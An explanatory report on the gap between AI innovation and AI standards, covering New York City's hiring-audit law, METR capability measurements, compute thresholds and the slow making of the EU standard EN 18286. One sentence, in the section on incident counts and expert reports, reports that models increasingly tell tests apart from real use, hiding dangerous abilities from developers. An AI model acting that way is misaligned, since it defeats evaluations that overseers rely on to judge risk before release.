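# Whether AI standards and safeguards can keep pace with AI innovation

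## What AI standards and safeguards are

AI standards are published documents that set out how organisations should build, test or manage artificial intelligence systems. AI safeguards are measures that prevent or limit harm from those systems. Developers release new AI models every few months, whereas a standard or a law often takes years to write. Policymakers, companies and researchers disagree about how much this difference in speed matters and whether to respond with faster rules, slower development or more reliance on the companies' own judgement.

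### Standards, laws and safeguards

The Croatian standards institute, HZN, formally defines a standard as a document "established by consensus and approved by a recognized body" that provides rules, guidelines or characteristics for common and repeated use. Consensus does not require unanimity. Under the joint procedure for information technology in ISO/IEC (1994), a draft became an international standard if at least 75% of the national bodies that voted approved it.

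*Standards for AI Governance* (Cihon, 2019) calls technical standards "nominally voluntary" but explains that a treaty or national law can mandate them, a government can demand them of its suppliers, and market pressure can make them hard to avoid. Some standards set requirements for the product, such as how robust a system must be. Others set requirements for a process, such as ISO/IEC 42001 on managing AI within an organisation, so a company can comply with them and still release a harmful product.

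A law applies whether or not the people it covers agree to it. A code of practice usually explains in detail how to meet a duty or behave well, and some codes are more binding than others. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) classes the European Union's code for general-purpose AI, which accompanies the EU AI Act, as non-binding. Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and other companies have nonetheless signed it, which commits them to reporting serious incidents.

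Safeguards can be technical or organisational. A developer can train a model to refuse dangerous requests, limit who has access to it, monitor how people use it, or require a review before release. An evaluation is a structured test of what a model can do, how it behaves or how well its safeguards work. It produces evidence, which prevents harm only if somebody acts on it. Much of the current debate concerns frontier models, meaning general-purpose models at or near the highest level of capability at the time. This group changes constantly, so a rule based on what one year's best model can do can be out of date by the next. The debate also concerns wide deployment, which means making a system available to the public or to many organisations rather than using it only inside the company that built it.

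A few organizations carry out most of the formal work on AI standards and safeguards. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) write international AI standards through a joint committee. The Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE) publishes its own standards, and the European committees CEN and CENELEC write standards that support EU law. In the United States, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) publishes voluntary guidance. Government AI security institutes, such as Britain's, test frontier models and study safeguards.

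### From a principle to a penalty

Few people dispute that AI systems should be safe and fair. For such a principle to affect a particular system, somebody has to turn it into a requirement, devise a test with a pass mark, check the system against the test, and impose a consequence if it fails. New York City, for example, has tried to regulate software that screens job applicants. *Null Compliance* (2024) describes the city's Local Law 144 as the first in the world to require organisations to conduct and publish bias audits of commercial algorithms.

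The principle that a hiring tool must not discriminate settles very little on its own, because an employer can reply that the tool never sees an applicant's race. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) examined a tool from the vendor pymetrics that scored applicants on how they played online games. The games contained no overt demographic information, but the tool's recommendations still differed by race. Whether that counts as discrimination depends on whether the principle applies to the tool's inputs or its outputs.

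The New York City Council's *Local Law No. 144 of 2021* focuses on the outcomes of automated employment decision tools. It bars employers from using one unless an independent auditor has examined it for bias within the past year. Employers must also publish a summary of the results and notify candidates. The Council passed the law in November 2021, and enforcement began in July 2023.

The wording of a requirement determines how much of the underlying principle it enforces. The NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023) covers a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, weights that output above every other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. An employer that gives the tool's score the same weight as an interview falls outside the rule. The rule also leaves out discrimination by age or disability, because the mandatory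 calculations cover only sex, race and ethnicity.

The test itself is simple arithmetic:

Impact ratio = selection rate of a group ÷ selection rate of the most selected group

In one of the department's invented examples, a tool advances 412 of 797 white applicants (52%) and 170 of 390 Black applicants (44%), for an impact ratio of 0.84. For tools that give scores, the auditor compares the share of each group that scores above the median. In a second invented example, 25% of Asian women and 75% of Hispanic men score above the median on "culture fit," for a ratio of 0.33.

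The city set no pass mark, so neither result is a pass or a fail. *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023), the department's guidance for employers, states that the law requires no specific action in response to an audit's results. Bengio and colleagues define an audit as a review of whether an organisation or system complies with a standard, policy or procedure, so by their definition the city's bias audit is closer to a measurement.

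Federal guidelines did contain a pass mark. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces American employment discrimination law, used the four-fifths rule, under which a ratio below 0.8 indicated adverse impact if the difference was also statistically significant. The result can depend on whether the auditor pools all applications or counts each position separately. Bommasani and colleagues found that, across all applications, pymetrics recommended 52.5% of Black applicants and 58.3% of white applicants, a ratio of 0.90. When they counted each position separately, as the federal guidelines prescribed, 10.62% of positions showed adverse impact on Black applicants. New York allows an auditor to pool data from several employers, even if they were hiring for different types of job, so a published average can hide adverse impact in individual positions.

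The federal government is now withdrawing its pass mark, the four-fifths rule. In June 2026 the US Justice Department concluded that the EEOC's guidelines were unconstitutional because they pressured employers to engage in racial discrimination. The law firm Crowell & Moring pointed out in *DOJ Guidance Backs Away From Disparate Impact Liability* (2026) that the opinion lacks the force of law and that employers could still face liability for unequal outcomes. On December 8 the EEOC voted 2–1 to rescind the rule, TrustList reported in *EEOC votes to rescind the Uniform Guidelines and the four-fifths rule*. Employers can still be held liable, but they lose the official number they could use to judge that risk. The commission also voted that day to end the workforce reports that companies had filed for 60 years, the Associated Press reported in *US civil rights agency drops 60-year-old requirement*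 (2026). New York's rule takes its race and sex categories from those reports, so the city may have to write its own definitions.

The test also needs an auditor, and New York excludes anyone who helped develop the tool or who works for, or has a financial interest in, the vendor or the employer. But the city does not approve auditors, and it has set no requirements for test data or statistical significance. According to *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024), the rules also leave auditors to decide how to gain access to the algorithm, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it. Two honest auditors could therefore publish different ratios for the same tool.

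Penalties start at $500 for a first violation, according to *Designing for Ethical AI* (2026). Employers face them for skipping the audit or the notices, whatever ratios the audit finds. Claims of actual discrimination go to a different agency, the city's Commission on Human Rights. Columbia News Service reported in *City's Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back* (2024) that by September 2024 around 25 companies had filed audits and the city had brought no enforcement action. The number of audits is hard to interpret because some employers may have ignored the law and others may have fallen outside its definition. Some had stopped using the tools altogether, which suggests that even an unenforced rule can change behaviour.

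Enforcement may still come. The law firm WilmerHale reported in *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026) that the department has gained money, staff and a new analytics division, and it advised companies to list their automated hiring tools.

### Three separate claims

Arguments about AI and its rules often run together three claims that call for different evidence.

One claim is that AI standards are still immature. Anyone can check this by asking whether a standard exists for a given risk, whether it contains something measurable, and whether two assessors would reach the same result. Luis Aranda, an economist at the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), told a 2026 summit that standards describe "what good looks like" without explaining how to measure it, as White reported in *The interplay between AI standards, regulations*. Some European organisations complained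 that they could not comply effectively with the AI Act until the promised standards arrived. The New York audit has the opposite problem, because it prescribes a measurement without defining a good result.

Another claim is that safeguards should be in place before wide deployment. This judgement favours ex ante rules, which a company must meet before release, over ex post rules, which assign liability or penalties after harm. A hiring tool can be subject to both New York's audit, an ex ante rule, and federal discrimination liability, an ex post one. Bengio and colleagues call the difficulty of timing an "evidence dilemma": governments may entrench measures that do not work if they act early, but may leave people exposed to serious harm if they wait for conclusive data. Where standards are immature, a cautious regulator may conclude that deployment should wait until good tests exist, while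 a sceptic may conclude that nobody should make poor tests compulsory.

The remaining claim is that leaving ethics to developers leaves a gap in governance. This claim is about who decides, so a person could hold it even if every standard were mature. Under self-regulation, companies write, apply and check their own rules. In 2025, twelve companies published or updated frontier safety frameworks, which are company policies that match safeguards to levels of dangerous capability. Bengio and colleagues found that most risk management initiatives remained voluntary, though a few jurisdictions had begun to write some practices into law.

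The vendor pymetrics tried to remove bias from each model it built, and its researchers found no differences in aggregate figures that would prompt legal scrutiny. Outside researchers found disparities when they analysed the company's data position by position. They could do this only because pymetrics agreed to share its data and accepted that it could not veto the findings. One vendor's records from 2018 to 2022 cannot establish how developers behave in general, but they show why an outside check can matter even when a company is trying to do the right thing.

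### What it means to keep pace

For standards and safeguards, keeping pace can mean keeping up with what AI models can do, how widely people use them, or how much harm they cause, and these grow at different speeds.

AI capabilities change fastest. In February 2026 Bengio and colleagues reported that AI agents could reliably complete some programming tasks that would take a person about half an hour, up from under 10 minutes a year earlier, and newer models have since gone well beyond that. A test keeps pace with capabilities if its results are still informative about the newest model. A legal definition can sometimes keep pace without revision. New York's definition covers tools that use machine learning, statistical modelling or data analytics to produce a score, classification, recommendation or ranking, so it can apply to a new language model as readily as to the simpler software of 2021.

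AI use spreads at its own pace. At least 700 million people were using leading AI systems every week by early 2026, according to the same report. More than half the population used AI in some countries, while the share probably remained below 10% across much of Africa, Asia and Latin America. Old or simple systems can also become widely used. The pymetrics models were tiny compared with a frontier model and learned from the game results of as few as 50 employees per role, yet they screened more than four million applications to 156 employers. Rules that keep up with use have to cover systems like these, and a government first has to know where they are. City & State (2026), covering a state comptroller's review, noted that New York City still relied on its agencies to report which AI tools they used, although the city said its latest annual list contained a record number.

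Harm is the hardest of the three to track. Bengio and colleagues found that systematic data on the frequency and severity of AI-related harms remained limited for most risks. A dangerous ability may do little damage while a developer keeps the model in-house, so a rule introduced a year after the ability emerges could still be in time to prevent harm. Harm can also build up for years before anyone measures it. For example, the independent analysis of the pymetrics applications, which date from 2018 to 2022, appeared in 2026.

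That analysis also found a harm that New York's audit cannot detect. Of the people who applied for ten positions through pymetrics, 4% were recommended for rejection from all ten, more than chance would predict if each decision were independent. The audit compares groups of applicants and does not track individuals across employers. Even if every tool had an up-to-date audit showing equal ratios for every group, the same vendor's software could still reject some applicants wherever they applied.

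## Why rules fall behind AI, and how the gap is measured

Decades before modern AI, scholars were describing rules that arrive too late for the technology they govern. Some attributed the delay to how little regulators can know about a technology when it is new, and others to how slowly institutions act.

### The control dilemma and the pacing problem

The British academic David Collingridge set out the control dilemma in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). He wrote that when a technology is new and still easy to change, "not enough can be known about its harmful social consequences" to justify controlling it. By the time those consequences are apparent, "control has become costly and slow."

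Regulators know little early on because the technology is unsettled. *Social Control of Technological Risks* explains that a technology's effects become evident only after people turn it into products, deploy them and scale them up. Control becomes costly later because other businesses and systems come to depend on the technology. Marchant, Allenby and Herkert (2011) call this "lock in" in *The Growing Gap Between Emerging Technologies and Legal-Ethical Oversight*.

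The dilemma applies to some AI systems more than others. A developer that runs a model on its own servers can retrain, restrict or withdraw it after release. But if a developer publishes the model's weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves), anyone can keep a copy, and no later rule can recall every copy.

To deal with the dilemma of control, Collingridge recommended keeping several technical options open, choosing technologies that tolerate mistakes, and preferring many small units to a few very large ones. These measures make it easier to change course once a harm appears, without requiring anyone to predict it. Genus and Stirling, in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, complain that researchers often cite the dilemma without engaging with the rest of his argument.

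The pacing problem is that technology develops faster than the law adapts. In *The Growing Gap Between Emerging Technologies and the Law*, Marchant (2011) argued that technologies were developing ever faster while legal institutions were, if anything, slowing down. Legislatures were often gridlocked, regulation had become rigid and courts moved slowly, which left some problems under obsolete rules and others without meaningful oversight.

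In one example from Marchant and colleagues, the US Congress tied pollution requirements to an ozone standard without allowing for changes to that standard, even though the same statute required the Environmental Protection Agency to update it periodically.

The control dilemma would remain even if a legislature could pass a law overnight, because it would not yet know what to prohibit. The pacing problem is separate and comes from slow lawmaking, so a legislature that needed five years to vote would face it even with perfect foresight.

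### Where the time goes

Before a rule can affect an AI system, people have to notice a problem, gather evidence, draft the rule, win agreement, apply it to real systems and enforce it. If each stage starts only after the previous one ends, the total delay is the sum of the time all six take.

Noticing what new AI models can do is slow partly because few organisations evaluate them. METR, a nonprofit that does, is one of the main sources of independent measurements. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that a single evaluation usually takes at least one to two weeks and that METR cannot evaluate every release. Its May 2026 update had no results for GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 or Grok 4.3.

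Some delay at this stage could be deliberate. In the introduction to the book by Marchant and colleagues, the legal scholar Andrew Askland considers whether the law could ignore most new technologies until they near the market. He replies that officials who start learning late may hold up the product while they catch up. They also lose the chance to influence its design.

Evidence can take longer still. The independent analysis of pymetrics' hiring records, for example, appeared four years after the last of those records.

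Drafting often continues after a law has passed. New York City began enforcing its hiring law 20 months after passing it, and officials wrote the detailed rule in the meantime. The EU AI Act also left much of its technical detail to standards bodies, and lawmakers have since postponed some of its main duties.

Applying and enforcing a rule take money and staff. Faster drafting would not have changed New York's lack of enforcement.

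### A simple model of the backlog

A little arithmetic shows how a difference in speed turns into a growing backlog. Suppose that a significant new AI capability arrives every T months, that preparing a safeguard for it takes S months, and that an institution prepares one safeguard at a time. After t months:

Backlog = t × (1/T − 1/S)

If a capability arrives every four months and a safeguard takes twelve, then after two years:

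24 × (1/4 − 1/12) = 6 − 2 = 4

Six capabilities have arrived, but only two have safeguards. The numbers are invented, but the pattern holds whenever S is larger than T.

The waiting time also grows. Suppose the first capability arrives in month 0 and the others follow in months 4, 8, 12, 16 and 20. The institution finishes its first safeguard in month 12 and its second in month 24, so the wait is 12 months for the first capability and 20 months for the second. The wait grows by eight months with each new capability and reaches 52 months for the sixth, although each safeguard still takes only 12 months of work.

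In the model, every capability is equally important and needs its own safeguard. In practice, many new capabilities need none, and one safeguard, such as a limit on who can use an AI model, can cover several. Finished safeguards in the model also always work and never expire. If old safeguards need repair, the institution has less time for new ones and the backlog grows faster.

The most important assumption is that safeguards are prepared one at a time. With three teams working in parallel, the institution would finish three safeguards a year, or one every four months on average. The backlog would stop growing but would not disappear, because each safeguard would still take a year to prepare, leaving about three recent capabilities without one at any given moment.

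T may also change. METR estimated that, on a combined benchmark score, Anthropic's models had been improving 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (EconoTimes, *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025*, 2026). METR thought AI had probably caused much of the acceleration but had no decisive evidence. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) gives the range as roughly 1.3 to 3 times the earlier rate.

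Benchmark scores don't measure how many new capabilities arrive, so these figures can't go directly into the formula. As an illustration, if capabilities arrived 1.9 times as often, T would fall from 4 months to about 2.1, and the two-year backlog would rise from four to more than nine. At the ends of the range, the backlog would be about six or sixteen.

Under the formula, there are two ways to reduce the backlog. Institutions can lower S, for example by adding teams or writing safeguards that each cover more capabilities, or developers can raise T by releasing new capabilities less often. Speeding up a single stage has a limited effect. If drafting takes three of the twelve months, halving that time lowers S to 10.5 months and reduces the two-year backlog from 4 to about 3.7.

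### How fast AI capabilities are growing

METR's time horizon is the best-known attempt to measure the speed of AI progress. METR pays skilled professionals to attempt tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and records how long the successful attempts take. It then gives an AI agent the same tasks, usually six times each, and fits a curve that predicts the agent's chance of success from the human time. In simplified form:

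Chance of success = 1 / (1 + (h/H)^b)

Here h is the time a human expert needs for the task, and b controls how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. H is the 50% time horizon, the value of h at which the predicted chance of success is one half.

A two-hour horizon refers to how long tasks take people, not how long the agent works. Agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. An agent with a two-hour horizon may not be able to do every job that takes a person two hours. METR compares its human testers to new hires who know little about a project, and its tasks have clear success criteria that a computer can check. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that took people between 90 minutes and three hours, it succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

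METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) gives different doubling times for different periods. The last two columns below show what each would imply if it continued.

| Period covered | Doubling time | Growth in one year | Growth in two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 3.6 times | 13 times |
| Since 2023 | 131 days | 6.9 times | 48 times |
| Since 2024 | 89 days | 17 times | about 300 times |

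By any of these figures, a standard that took two years to write would apply to models very different from those its authors had in mind. But the figures depend heavily on the period and tasks chosen. When METR expanded its suite from 170 to 228 tasks in January 2026, its estimate of the doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131, even though most of the models were the same.

Outside analysts have tested how much the trend depends on METR's method. METR treats the human time for each task as exact, even when few people completed it. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, accounted for the uncertainty in those times and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. The horizons themselves changed more, rising by 28–47% when failed human attempts were counted. METR may also have given its harder tasks to more skilled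 people, a bias that might change the doubling time and that the analysis could not rule out.

Another problem is that some of the apparent speed may come from the time-horizon scale itself. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) used results from 26 AI systems and found that tasks between about 2 and 30 minutes long were almost equally difficult for AI. A rise in the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than a rise from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold. METR puts the March 2023 version of GPT-4 at 3.5 minutes and Claude Sonnet 3.7 at 60, so models passed through this easier range during the period that produced the faster doubling times.

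The tests are also running out of difficult tasks. In January 2026, the researcher Ajeya Cotra predicted that the best model's horizon would reach about 24 hours by the end of the year. Within weeks, METR estimated that Claude Opus 4.6 had reached about 12 hours, up from about five for the best model when Cotra made the forecast. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) called the forecasts much too conservative but did not take the new number literally, because its 95% confidence interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours.

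The suite contained only 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and METR had measured human times for five of them. With so few hard tasks, small choices in the analysis matter more. In March, METR (2026) corrected a modelling mistake that had inflated some recent results. The correction lowered those results by up to 20% and had a smaller effect on older models. In May, METR warned that its measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

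METR published a new assessment in November with longer and more open-ended tasks. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, warn that this progress is also getting harder to measure. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), some abilities continued to grow exponentially, but models were weaker at tasks that required judgement. When models designed evaluations, METR's staff considered none of them useful. Still, newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 had reached "borderline above the bar" on that work, up from "clearly below the bar" a year earlier.

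A simpler measure is FrontierMath, a benchmark of difficult mathematics problems whose answers a computer can check, run by the research organisation Epoch AI. When Epoch launched the hardest level, Tier 4, in July 2025, the best model scored about 5%. In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on a revised version, the news outlet QbitAI reported. Epoch then declared the tier saturated, meaning it could no longer separate the best models. A regulator that had built a rule around Tier 4 scores would have needed a new test after 14 months.

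METR's original suite and FrontierMath favour problems with checkable answers. Developers can train models on such problems by automatically rewarding correct answers, so these tests probably measure the areas where AI improves fastest. They are a poor guide to how quickly models improve at tasks such as advising patients.

### What incident counts and expert reports add

No measure of governance is as precise as a time horizon. Stanford University's *AI Index 2026*, an annual collection of data on AI, offers two indirect measures. Recorded AI incidents rose 55%, from 233 in 2024 to 362 in 2025. Developers also report safety benchmark results less often than capability benchmark results, which makes it harder for outsiders to compare their models' safety.

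An incident count includes only events that someone noticed, connected to AI and reported. More journalists looking for AI stories could raise the total even if AI caused no more harm. The count also doesn't adjust for how much AI is used. If AI use grew by more than 55% in 2025, recorded incidents per use fell, although more people may have been harmed overall.

The incident total gives a minor embarrassment the same weight as a death. It also misses harm that no individual can see. If the same vendor's software rejects an applicant ten times, the applicant has no way of knowing why and is unlikely to report an incident. Even a perfect count could not show whether rules were late, because some incidents break existing rules and others would happen under any rule.

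Expert reviewers use their judgement to fill some of these gaps. In July 2026 a United Nations panel called AI "neither inherently good nor bad" and concluded that policymakers were struggling to keep up with it and that the world needed better safeguards (Moon, 2026, *UN report says policymakers are struggling to keep up*).

Bengio and colleagues attribute the mismatch to AI systems becoming more capable quickly while evidence about their risks emerges slowly and is hard to assess. Models increasingly distinguish tests from real use, so a developer can miss a dangerous ability before release. This slows the second stage of rule-making just as the first is becoming more urgent.

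Their report also shows that some safeguards can move much faster than law. In 2025, several companies could not rule out that their new models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons, so they added safeguards and released the models anyway. A company can do this within a single product launch because it needs no outside agreement. S can therefore be shorter for a company's own safeguard than for a public standard on the same risk. The drawback is that the company also decides whether its safeguard is good enough.

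### How a rule goes stale

A rule can be adopted on time and still become outdated. Askland writes that regulations often address "a snapshot of a technology" that is already moving away from the concepts in the rule. Legal thresholds based on training compute are an example.

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations poses systemic risk, and gives its developer extra duties. California's 2025 law on frontier AI sets its threshold at 10²⁶. Lawmakers like compute because developers can estimate it before training starts, and because larger training runs have usually produced more capable models.

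Engineers often use this approximation for a language model:

Training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Parameters are a model's adjustable numbers, and tokens are the fragments of text it learns from. Training a model with 70 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens takes about 6.3 × 10²⁴ operations, which is below the European threshold.

The developer can then let the finished model do more work on each question. Generating an answer takes roughly 2 × parameters × tokens generated operations. If our example model writes 500 tokens, it uses about 7 × 10¹³ operations. If it first works through 50,000 tokens of intermediate steps, it uses about a hundred times as many. The extra work does not change the legal total because it happens after training.

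Bengio and colleagues found that this technique, inference-time scaling, had produced particularly large gains on complex problems in mathematics, software engineering and science. OpenAI released o1, the first prominent model built around it, in September 2024, a month after the AI Act entered into force. The threshold still captures some of this change, because developers teach models to reason this way through additional training, which counts toward the total. But two models with the same total under the Act can now differ greatly in what they can do.

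The threshold can also cover too many models. As chips become cheaper, more developers will train models that exceed a fixed threshold but are no longer near the frontier. The AI Act's drafters anticipated both errors and allowed the European Commission to change the threshold and to designate a model below it as posing systemic risk. Officials still have to notice the problem and gather evidence before they use those powers.

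Lawmakers can also write rules that do not mention a particular technology. *Governing rapid technological change* (Ojanen, Anttila and colleagues, 2025) describes this "technology neutrality" as a main tool for making EU law last. New York City took this approach by defining a hiring tool broadly, although it narrowed the law in other ways.

Ojanen and colleagues surveyed 29 European experts in two rounds in 2024. The experts broadly agreed that whether AI rules last will depend more on implementation and enforcement than on technical details or scope. The survey collected opinions and did not measure which laws had survived. Only two people from industry answered the first round, and one answered the second. But the experts' view fits New York's experience, where the definition of AI aged well while the law went largely unenforced.

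### Whether slow adoption leaves more time

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that measures of capability make it seem as if institutions have less time than they do. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they distinguish inventing new AI methods from developing useful products and spreading those products through the economy. They argue that invention can be fast, but people and organisations change their habits slowly. Factories took decades to benefit fully from electricity because owners had to redesign their buildings and working methods around it.

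They expect AI to spread especially slowly where mistakes are dangerous, because hospitals and similar organisations already face strict rules and need proof that a system works. On this view, T in the backlog model should measure the time between new capabilities coming into wide use, not between inventions. If that time were twelve months instead of four, T would equal S and the backlog would stay at zero.

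The number of users weakens this argument. According to Bengio and colleagues, people have adopted AI faster than they adopted the personal computer. More than a billion people now use it. A chatbot needs no new building or machine, so the comparison with electricity understates how quickly people can start using AI.

Narayanan and Kapoor reply that starting to use AI is different from reorganising work around it. They cited a 2024 survey in which about 40% of American adults had used generative AI, but it assisted only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours. Use has grown since then, but the distinction is still important because a billion users could include many people who only ask for a recipe once a week.

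Recent evidence from inside AI companies supports part of their case. OpenAI reported in November 2026 that its models did worse on real tasks from its employees than on METR's original tasks, according to Newsroom America. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared such internal data with projections of METR's trend. At an 80% success rate, the projected task lengths were 33 times as long as those OpenAI observed and 41 times as long as those Google observed. Because the projections convert scores from another index into time horizons, these ratios do not measure the error in METR's own results. Still, the gap suggests that a regulator should not plan for workplace automation by extending the METR curve.

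Slow adoption gives regulators more time to respond to some risks than to others. An employer has to buy a system, connect it to company records and train staff before it can affect many workers, which gives a labour regulator some warning. But a criminal needs only access to a capable model. Bengio and colleagues found growing evidence that criminals and groups associated with governments were using AI in cyberattacks, which can do serious damage even if most businesses have barely changed how they work. AI companies are also early users of their own models. If those models speed up AI research, as METR suspects they have at Anthropic, capabilities can accelerate before the rest of the economy adopts the models.

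Institutions may also fail to use the time they have. The pymetrics tools took several years to spread, as Narayanan and Kapoor would expect, but had screened millions of job applications before New York's law took effect.

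## How an AI standard is written and why it takes years

EN 18286, the first standard written to support the European Union's AI Act, gained legal effect almost 41 months after the European Commission, the EU's executive body, asked for it. Its main dates are public, so we can work out how long each stage took.

### What the AI Act leaves to standards

The EU AI Act sorts AI systems by risk. It bans a few practices, imposes detailed duties on high-risk systems, requires some others to be transparent and leaves the rest alone. A separate chapter covers general-purpose models.

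AI can count as high-risk under either of two annexes to the EU AI Act. Annex III lists sensitive uses, including hiring, critical infrastructure and law enforcement. Annex I covers AI in products that already have to meet EU safety rules, such as medical devices.

Under the EU AI Act, the provider of a high-risk system, usually the company that developed it, must manage the system's risks, control the quality of its data, keep logs, allow for human oversight and make it accurate enough for its purpose. The Act does not specify how accurate a hiring tool, for example, must be. The European Commission explained, in reply to a complaint about AI standards, that EU product law has left such details to standards since 1985.

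Harmonised standards, which the Commission requests and then cites in the EU's Official Journal, fill these gaps. They are voluntary but have much of the force of law, because if a provider follows one, authorities must presume that its system meets the legal requirements the standard covers. An authority that disagrees has to prove its case. A provider that doesn't follow the standard has to demonstrate compliance itself, which usually costs more.

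### From proposal to publication

CEN and CENELEC write the AI Act's standards through a joint committee, JTC 21, which they set up in June 2021. According to the Council of the EU's *Standards in support of AI Act* (2025), its members come from organisations in more than 20 countries and include large and small businesses, researchers, consumer groups and charities. Experts join through their national standards bodies. Seven Commission officials attend as observers. They cannot vote and do not write the text, but they can warn the experts when a draft departs from the law.

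A standard starts as a proposal. If the national bodies accept it, a working group of experts writes a draft and sends it to the wider committee for comment. The group may revise this committee draft several times before the members agree to show it to outsiders.

The draft then goes to public enquiry. Each national body collects comments from anyone in its country and votes on the draft. The working group goes through the comments and revises the text. The national bodies then normally hold a formal yes-or-no vote on the revised text. CEN and CENELEC publish an approved standard, and their members must adopt it as a national standard without changing it.

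A harmonised standard needs two extra steps. The Commission must first request the standard, because only requested standards can be cited, as CEN-CENELEC's *From policy to practice* (2026) explains. After publication, Commission officials check the standard against the law and decide whether to cite it.

The experts look for consensus throughout the process. ISO and IEC define consensus as general agreement without sustained opposition on important issues from any important group concerned. Members can't block a draft just because they dislike it, but the committee has to try to resolve serious objections, which can take much longer than counting votes.

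### The making of EN 18286

The Commission requested standards in ten areas on 22 May 2023, when the AI Act was still a proposal, and set a deadline of April 2025. Starting early should have saved time by letting experts draft the standards while politicians finished the law.

The plan did not work well for EN 18286, the standard for quality management systems. These are the policies, responsibilities and checks that a company uses to make sure its products meet requirements. ISO and IEC had published an international standard for managing AI, ISO/IEC 42001, in December 2023. But in May 2024 the Commission's AI Office indicated that this standard did not fully match the Act's final text, according to Smith's guide to the draft, *prEN 18286, Artificial Intelligence*. The standards bodies approved a new European project in October 2024, 17 months after the request.

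By then CEN and CENELEC had already reported significant delays, and they later missed the April 2025 deadline. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Decision of 23.6.2025 on a standardisation request* (2025) replaced the original request and set a new deadline of 31 August 2025, ten weeks away. That deadline was already impossible to meet, because no draft had reached public enquiry and the enquiry on EN 18286 alone would last 12 weeks.

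In October 2025 the technical boards of CEN and CENELEC agreed on a fast track. A small group of experts would finish six of the most delayed drafts. A draft that received a positive result in the public enquiry could skip the formal vote. The boards wanted the standards available by the last quarter of 2026. *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* defends the decision.

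The enquiry on EN 18286 opened two weeks later, on 30 October. The standards bodies approved the text in June 2026 (CEN-CENELEC, *First Standard Approved under the AI Act*, 2026) and announced its publication on 30 July (CEN-CENELEC, *EN 18286 in the Spotlight*, 2026). According to Digital Policy Alert, the standard gained legal effect on 14 October, after the Commission cited it in the Official Journal.

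| Stage of EN 18286 | Dates | Time taken |
|---|---|---|
| Request to approval of the project | 22 May 2023 to October 2024 | About 17 months |
| Drafting | October 2024 to 30 October 2025 | About 12 months |
| Public enquiry | 30 October 2025 to 22 January 2026 | 12 weeks |
| Comments and approval | 22 January to 11 June 2026 | About 4.5 months |
| Publication | 11 June to 30 July 2026 | 7 weeks |
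| Review and citation | 30 July to 14 October 2026 | 2.5 months |
| Total | 22 May 2023 to 14 October 2026 | Almost 41 months |

The longest stage came before anyone approved the project. After approval, the experts took about 21 months to produce the published standard.

The fast track probably made little difference to this standard. A commercial catalogue, iTeh Standards' *Artificial intelligence* (2026), records that a vote closed on 11 June, which suggests that EN 18286 had a formal vote after all. Even if CEN and CENELEC had skipped the whole period between enquiry and approval, the total time would have fallen only from 41 months to about 36.

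The Commission made its request two months after OpenAI released GPT-4, and EN 18286 gained legal effect a month after GPT-6 Astra saturated the hardest level of FrontierMath. The delay matters less for EN 18286 than it would for most AI standards, because this standard covers how a company works rather than what its models can do.

### Why the experts needed so long

In September 2025, the committee's secretariat told EU governments that the work was slow because the standards were complex and the first of their kind, consensus took time, and many of the experts had never drafted a standard before. The inexperience came from the committee's popularity, which made it more representative but left it with more people to train and more views to reconcile.

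Smith adds that the Commission asked for standards in areas with no established state of the art. Standards committees usually choose between methods that engineers already use. For parts of the AI Act, the experts had to work out the method first, so they spent some of the time on unfinished research.

The standards also depend on each other. EN 18286 requires a provider to manage risks, but the details belong in a separate standard on risk management. That standard was still a working draft when EN 18286 went to public enquiry. Experts may have to return to a finished document when they agree on the next one.

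Standards are slow in other industries too. Smith points out that the revision of Europe's main cement standard has taken more than a decade, and that manufacturers of radio equipment had no harmonised standard for some cybersecurity duties until 2025. Cement changes much less than AI does, so fast technology can't explain the whole delay. AI's speed does make delays more harmful, because AI systems may change so much in ten years that a standard no longer describes them, which is unlikely with cement.

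### How late standards delayed the law

The AI Act's first bans applied from 2 February 2025, and its duties for general-purpose models from 2 August 2025. Most of the remaining rules, including the duties for high-risk uses in Annex III, were due to apply from 2 August 2026. As that date approached, the Commission had not cited any standards for them.

The European Parliament and Council responded with *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), better known as the Digital Omnibus on AI. It postponed the Annex III duties by 16 months, to 2 December 2027, and the duties for AI in Annex I products by a year, to 2 August 2028. The regulation entered into force on 27 July 2026, six days before the Annex III duties were originally due to apply.

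According to its preamble, late standards, missing guidance and the slow creation of national authorities made compliance harder and more expensive than expected. Lawmakers could still have kept the original date, because the Act does not require anyone to use a harmonised standard. They postponed it because they decided that the extra cost of complying without standards was too high.

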